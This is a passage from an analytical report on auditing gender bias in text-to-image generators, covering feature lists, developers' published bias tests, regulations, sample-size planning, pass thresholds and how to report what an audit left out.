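A fixed list makes it easy to repeat an audit. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) ran the same evaluation code on more than 100 models to track how bias had changed over time, which would be difficult if every model had its own list of features. The drawback is that a fixed list can leave out relevant features, as Mannering's left out aprons.

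Open vocabularies cover more but are harder to compare. In SODA, for example, one feature of cars had three different names across the models' separate lists. Kolli and colleagues automatically merged labels such as "lab coat" and "white medical coat", which helps, but merging can also affect the results. If a labeller calls the same garment a "jacket" on men and a "blazer" on women, keeping the labels separate creates a gender gap that isn't in the images, but merging them could hide real differences in who is shown in jackets and who in blazers.

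Whichever list of features auditors use, they have to finalize it before comparing images of men and women. If an auditor has 50 images of each gender and checks 500 features, each with a 20% chance of appearing in any image regardless of gender, the largest of the 500 gaps would typically be about 25 percentage points from luck alone. An auditor who looked at the gaps first and then listed the "interesting" features would fill the list with such flukes. Testing them on the same images would seem to confirm them, but testing them on new images would not.

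The 2025 version of SODA came close to this mistake. Choi and colleagues showed GPT-4o 18 sample images of each product from each model, two for every prompt, and asked for attributes that could distinguish the groups. They rightly fixed the list before labelling all the images, but they had already selected the attributes for being different. The average divergence therefore describes the attributes on which the groups seemed to differ most, and probably overstates the difference in the product as a whole. The permutation test doesn't correct for this, because it takes the list as given.

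A cut-off can favour lopsided features. Wu and colleagues dropped an object from one chart if its highest count was below 20. An object with counts of 20 and 0 would stay, while one with 19 and 19 would go, despite appearing nearly twice as often. POSE's 8% cut-off has the same flaw, because a phrase needs to reach it for only one gender. A cut-off based on the combined count would avoid this problem.

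The labelling model also has to stay the same between audits. If a company updates a hosted labeller, a gap may shrink because the labeller changed, not the generator. Auditors who keep their old images can check this by running the new labeller on them.

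## How far an audit should look

Auditors can now check hundreds of features in a generated image, including tools, poses and backgrounds. The companies that make image generators publish results on far fewer. OpenAI and Google describe their tests in system cards and model cards, documents they release alongside a new model. In six of these cards from 2025 and 2026, the only bias results concern the gender, race and skin tone of the people in the images.

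### What developers publish

Those results come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI wrote prompts that left gender open, such as "a doctor" or "three construction workers", and ran each one 20 times. Entropy in this table is 0 if a prompt always produces the same gender and 1 if it produces an even split.

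| | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in images of individuals | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts for individuals that produced both genders | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy, individuals | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Men, in images of groups | 61% | 56% |
| Prompts for groups that produced both genders | 95% | 100% |
| Entropy, groups | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The newer generator did better on every measure, but 54% of its prompts for individuals still produced only one gender in 20 tries. If every prompt had the same 21% chance of producing a woman, about 99% of them would have produced both genders, so the women must be concentrated in certain prompts. Some prompts must have produced mostly women, because an average of 21% with no prompt above 50% would give an entropy of at least 0.42, and the measured entropy was lower.

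OpenAI acknowledges that images contain many details the prompt doesn't specify, and wants the model to fill them in with a relevant range of possibilities. But it published no test of objects, clothes, poses or settings. Its one other bias test checks whether the people generated for prompts such as "the founding fathers" have the expected attributes, and the generator scored 97%.

OpenAI's later cards contain no bias results. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generated 3,112 images in standard mode from prompts designed to break its content rules, and measured how many violations its filters caught. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* divides similar results into nine categories, including sexual content, hate and violence, none of which covers an image of a woman engineer smiling beside an idle machine.

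Google publishes even less about bias. Its *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) says specialist teams evaluated "representation", but gives no results and doesn't explain which features they checked. Google also tested Imagen 4 for "over-sexualization", which concerns how people are shown, but published no breakdown by gender. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) has no bias results either, although the model's product page mentions evaluations of representation.

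The same is true of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026). It gives human ratings for ten kinds of image editing, and it lists known limitations such as blurry small text and confusion between left and right, but not stereotypes.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, comes closest to checking objects that the prompt doesn't mention. In its documentation for the Titan Image Generator, AWS explains that a picture of a kitchen should contain things like a refrigerator and a microwave, but not a couch or a tiger. This tests only whether the objects are plausible, so a kitchen with a refrigerator passes even if the generator puts women in kitchens five times as often as men. AWS leaves the standard of fairness to whoever evaluates the images.

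Companies may well run wider tests than they publish. Outsiders can't learn anything from those tests, though, and shouldn't assume that they exist.

### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act (2024) deals with bias mainly through data. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm fundamental rights. Generating stock photos is not on the list of high-risk uses. Providers of general-purpose models, which can include large image generators, must document how they detect identifiable biases in their data, where applicable. The Act also requires providers to mark generated images as artificial, but it doesn't require them to count the women in those images or the tools the women are holding.

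The Generative AI Profile (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary but closer to the subject. It warns that image generators underrepresent women in pictures of jobs such as judge and chief executive, and have difficulty avoiding stereotypes even when a prompt includes features that contradict them, as Zhang and colleagues found with men in dresses. But NIST's example bias benchmarks, such as Winogender, are for text. NIST recommends choosing tests that suit the use and recording their limitations, and lets auditors choose which image features to examine.

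International standards don't settle how far an audit should look. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers how to treat unwanted bias in systems that assign labels or predict numbers (classification and regression). IEEE 7003 (2024) sets out a process for identifying and documenting bias in algorithms generally, but a company could follow it carefully and still decide to look only at faces.

### Arguments over breadth

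Smith and colleagues already define stereotyping to include settings, clothing, posture and signs of economic status that the prompt didn't ask for, so an audit can look beyond the face without a new definition of bias. Measuring these details also has a practical benefit, because companies tend to work on what they measure. OpenAI named entropy and the share of prompts with mixed results as its key measures of progress on gender, and neither reflects how people are shown.

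The obvious objection to a broader audit is the work it requires. Adding features to an existing face count takes fairly little work, because the auditor already has the images and only needs more labels. Testing every feature in every job on every generator takes much more, and it produces many false alarms. Statistical corrections and fresh images can deal with most of the false alarms, but they require still more images and don't show whether a real difference matters.

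Backgrounds raise a different problem, because nobody has statistics on how many engineers stand in front of brick walls. Auditors can instead compare images of men and women in the same job. Brick walls could appear behind 5% of both or 50% of both without indicating bias. This comparison needs no outside figures, but it assumes that men and women should look alike in that respect, which is reasonable for tools but less so for dresses. Wan and colleagues argue that definitions of bias should be grounded in social harms. That would be a good reason to audit tools and not brick walls, although the evidence that particular objects harm viewers is limited.

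A long list of features can also distract from who is shown. If a report finds that a generator almost never draws women as judges, and also that women hold mugs slightly more often than men, the second finding should get less space. This is a good reason to report the face count first and separately, but a weaker reason not to measure anything else, particularly since OpenAI's and Google's 2026 cards give no face counts either.

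Users can fix part of the problem themselves because, as OpenAI points out, they can specify attributes in their prompts. This works well for gender but less well for pose. In POSE, adding an instruction to the prompt removed less than a fifth of the role-specific gap. Users also have to notice the pattern first, which is hard from a single picture.

On balance, auditors should look beyond the face but not try to test everything. It would be sensible for developers to run broad, open-ended searches, since they control the seeds and can see the rewritten prompts. Their customers could then test a short list of features in the kinds of pictures they use.

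### Three uses, three scopes

The right prompts and features depend on what the images are for.

| Use | Neutral prompts | Stated gender | No people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock photos of workers | yes, to count who appears | yes, the main test of depiction | no |
| Product images | as a baseline | only as the intended buyer | yes, the main test |
| Illustrated scenes | yes, the main test | yes, with the roles swapped | only if the book has empty rooms |

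A stock-photo agency needs to count the women and men the generator draws when the prompt doesn't state a gender, because a customer who searches for "engineer" will see whatever it draws by default. The agency also needs to test prompts that state the gender, because other customers will ask for a woman engineer. The most important features are whether the person is doing the job, what they are holding, where they are looking and how old they seem, while wall colour probably doesn't matter.

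For product images, an auditor can compare men's and women's versions, add a control such as "laptop for adults", and include prompts that mention gender only in passing. Useful features to compare include colour, shape, printed text and background. The auditor should also record how often a person appears despite the instructions, since Choi and colleagues found many such images on one generator.

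Illustrated scenes, such as those in children's books, often contain several people, so an audit can check who does what. A neutral prompt such as "two children and a broken bicycle" shows whether the boy repairs it while the girl watches. The auditor can then request the opposite arrangement. Smith and colleagues describe a study by Malakouti and Kovashka in which prompts such as "boy feeding woman" tended to produce a woman feeding a boy. The auditor should also count each picture as one observation, even if it shows five people, because people in the same scene aren't independent.

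Audits should test image editing separately. OpenAI advertises that users can change an image's setting, style or composition while keeping more of the details. An auditor could take a picture of a man tightening a bolt with a spanner, ask the generator to make the person a woman, and check whether the spanner is still there. Google DeepMind already has people rate the quality of edits to characters and objects, so adding this check should be easy.

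### A plan for 20 jobs and four generators

Suppose a stock-photo agency wants to compare four generators on 20 jobs. It wants to know about any feature that appears with 10% of the men but 20% of the women, or the reverse. The number of images it needs for each gender is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. For a test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, *z*₂ is 0.84. The result is

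(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.10² = 196

or about 200 images per gender. For two genders, 20 jobs and four generators, that comes to 200 × 2 × 20 × 4 = 32,000 images.

If the agency checks 500 features, it makes 500 × 20 × 4 = 40,000 comparisons, about 2,000 of which would look significant by chance alone. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons, which raises *z*₁ to about 4.85 and *n* to about 810. The agency then needs 129,600 images, and its labelling model has to produce about 65 million yes-or-no labels.

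A small first pass makes this manageable. The agency generates 20 images per gender for each job on each generator, 3,200 in all, and checks all 500 features. It then pools the 20 jobs to get 400 images per gender on each generator. If a feature appears in 10% of one gender's images and 20% of the other's, it has about a 98% chance of being flagged at the uncorrected 5% level. About 25 features per generator will also be flagged by chance, but these false positives do little harm at this stage.

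From these candidates, the agency picks the ten features per generator that matter most for its photos. It fixes the list and generates new images for the five jobs that customers request most often. This leaves 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 comparisons, so *z*₁ falls to 3.66 and *n* to about 510. The second pass requires 510 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 20,400 images.

| Plan | Images | Questions for the labelling model |
|---|---|---|
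| One pass, 20 jobs, no correction | 32,000 | 16 million |
| One pass, 20 jobs, corrected | 129,600 | 65 million |
| One pass, 5 jobs, corrected | 29,200 | 14.6 million |
| Two passes, second on 5 jobs | 23,600 | 1.8 million |

Compared with the corrected test of all 20 jobs, the two-pass plan needs 82% fewer images and 97% fewer labels. Most of the saving in images comes from testing five jobs in depth instead of 20. If both plans cover five jobs, the first pass saves only 19% of the images but 88% of the labels. An agency should therefore focus on choosing which jobs to test if images are its main expense, and on choosing features if labels are.

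The plan's first pass can miss a gender gap that occurs in only one job. If a gavel appears with 20% of male judges and 10% of female judges, but in no other job, combining 20 jobs shrinks the gap from 10 points to half a point, so the first pass would almost certainly miss it. The agency can reduce this problem by grouping specific objects under a general feature, such as "holds a tool of the job", but the combined result won't show which tool is responsible.

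The figure of 200 also depends on the images being independent and the labels being perfect. Generating the man's and the woman's image from the same seed can reduce it. A correlation of 0.3 between the paired images would cut the requirement from 196 to about 140 pairs. Labelling errors increase it. If the labeller finds 90% of the real cases and reports the feature in 5% of the images that lack it, the apparent rates become 13.5% and 22%, and the agency needs about 310 images per gender.

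Prompt wording matters too. Two hundred pairs from one sentence are good evidence about that sentence, but they don't show whether the gap persists when the wording changes. It is better to spread the pairs over ten wordings, even though this makes the estimate less precise if the gap varies between wordings. If the differences between men and women have a correlation of 0.05 within each wording, 200 pairs from ten wordings give only about as much precision as 100 independent pairs.

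Chakraborty and colleagues looked for gender gaps using 50 image pairs per job. With 50 independent images per gender, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and about 32%, but would usually miss one between 10% and 20%. The study's combined results for each generator are more precise because they draw on 1,000 pairs.

### Targets and pass marks

Suppose the agency finds that women are 6 percentage points less likely than men to be shown working. It can't tell from the audit whether to reject the generator unless it has decided what it wants and how much deviation it will accept.

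Smith and colleagues distinguish target fairness from threshold fairness. To assess target fairness, a study names an ideal, such as equal numbers of men and women, and measures how far the results are from it. To assess threshold fairness, it also sets an acceptable range, such as a share of women between 45% and 55% after allowing for sampling error. In their terms, a study that measures a difference without naming an ideal is a study of bias, not fairness.

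They consider a target sufficient for exploratory work and for comparing models. Someone who claims that a model is fair, or fit to release, should also set a threshold in advance. Otherwise any reduction in the gap can be called a success, and readers can't compare studies that used different standards for what was acceptable.

Few studies meet this standard, and the boundary is not always clear. Smith and colleagues' survey lists Naik and Nushi's comparison with the US workforce under target fairness in one place and under threshold fairness in another. OpenAI's gender test has neither a target nor a threshold. The company wants more varied results but says no single balance is correct.

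For objects and poses, the natural target is the same rate for men and women in the same job. A threshold could then be a gap of less than 10 percentage points in how often they are shown performing a task. To allow for sampling error, the agency could pass a generator only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −10 and 10 points. These are some possible results if about half of the people in the images are working:

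| Images per gender | Measured gap | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 3 points | −3 to 9 | pass |
| 430 | 6 points | 0 to 12 | undecided |
| 430 | 18 points | 12 to 24 | fail |
| 50 | 0 points | −16 to 16 | undecided |

A small audit can't clear a generator under this rule, but it can under the more common practice of looking for a significant difference. With 50 images per gender, even a measured gap of 19 points would not be significant at the 5% level, so a company could "pass" by testing as few images as possible.

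The choice of labelling model can also determine the result. POSE gives two estimates of the gap in performing a task, 6 and 19 points, so whether the gap falls within a 10-point limit depends on the labelling model. An agency that wants to use a pass mark should first check its labelling model against human labels for the features it plans to judge.

The 10-point limit is a value judgement that the agency should explain, since no experiment shows it is the right one. Technical limits hardly justify a loose threshold, at least where editing is possible. When Chakraborty and colleagues edited the image of the man into a woman, only 2 to 5% of the original role-specific gap in pose, activity and objects remained. They also set a tolerance when deciding how many early steps the man and the woman should share, choosing the largest number that lowered the proportion of images with the requested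 gender by no more than 2 percentage points.

A generator can meet a limit on the gap between men and women and still produce bad results. One that shows everyone posing has no gap, so the agency might also require at least 60% of each gender to be shown working. A gap limit can also miss large relative differences in rare features. If something appears with 1% of men and 8% of women, the gap is within 10 points even though the feature is eight times as common with women. A limit on the ratio would catch this, but checking it requires more images because the counts are small.

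Pass marks also work badly in large numbers. With 430 images per gender, a generator with no gap has about an 80% chance of passing the test for one feature. If the agency sets ten such limits and the results are independent, that generator has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing all ten. It makes more sense to set limits for two or three important features and report the rest, including most backgrounds, without a verdict. The agency might still set a limit for whether the person is in a workplace or at home, since that can change what the picture implies about their job.

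### Reporting what the audit left out

An audit report should make clear which images its results apply to by listing the prompts, languages, groups, exact generator versions and test dates. If the system rewrites prompts, the auditor should publish the rewritten versions or state that they weren't available. The report should also state how many images the auditor discarded and why.

Auditors should report which features they looked for and what they found, so that readers can tell whether they looked for aprons and found no difference, looked but had too few images, or never looked. They should also report any cut-offs, because a feature that fell below one may be missing from the results because it was never tested.

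Existing cards don't go this far. OpenAI warns that its results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 apply only to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the models and safeguards it tested. This warning is useful, but OpenAI doesn't mention in the limitations section that the published tests leave out bias, which it could have done in one sentence.

For each feature without a significant gap, the report should give the smallest gap that the audit could reliably have detected. A finding of "no difference in tools" means little if the audit had 50 images per gender and would usually have missed a doubling, from 10% to 20%, in the share of images that show tools.
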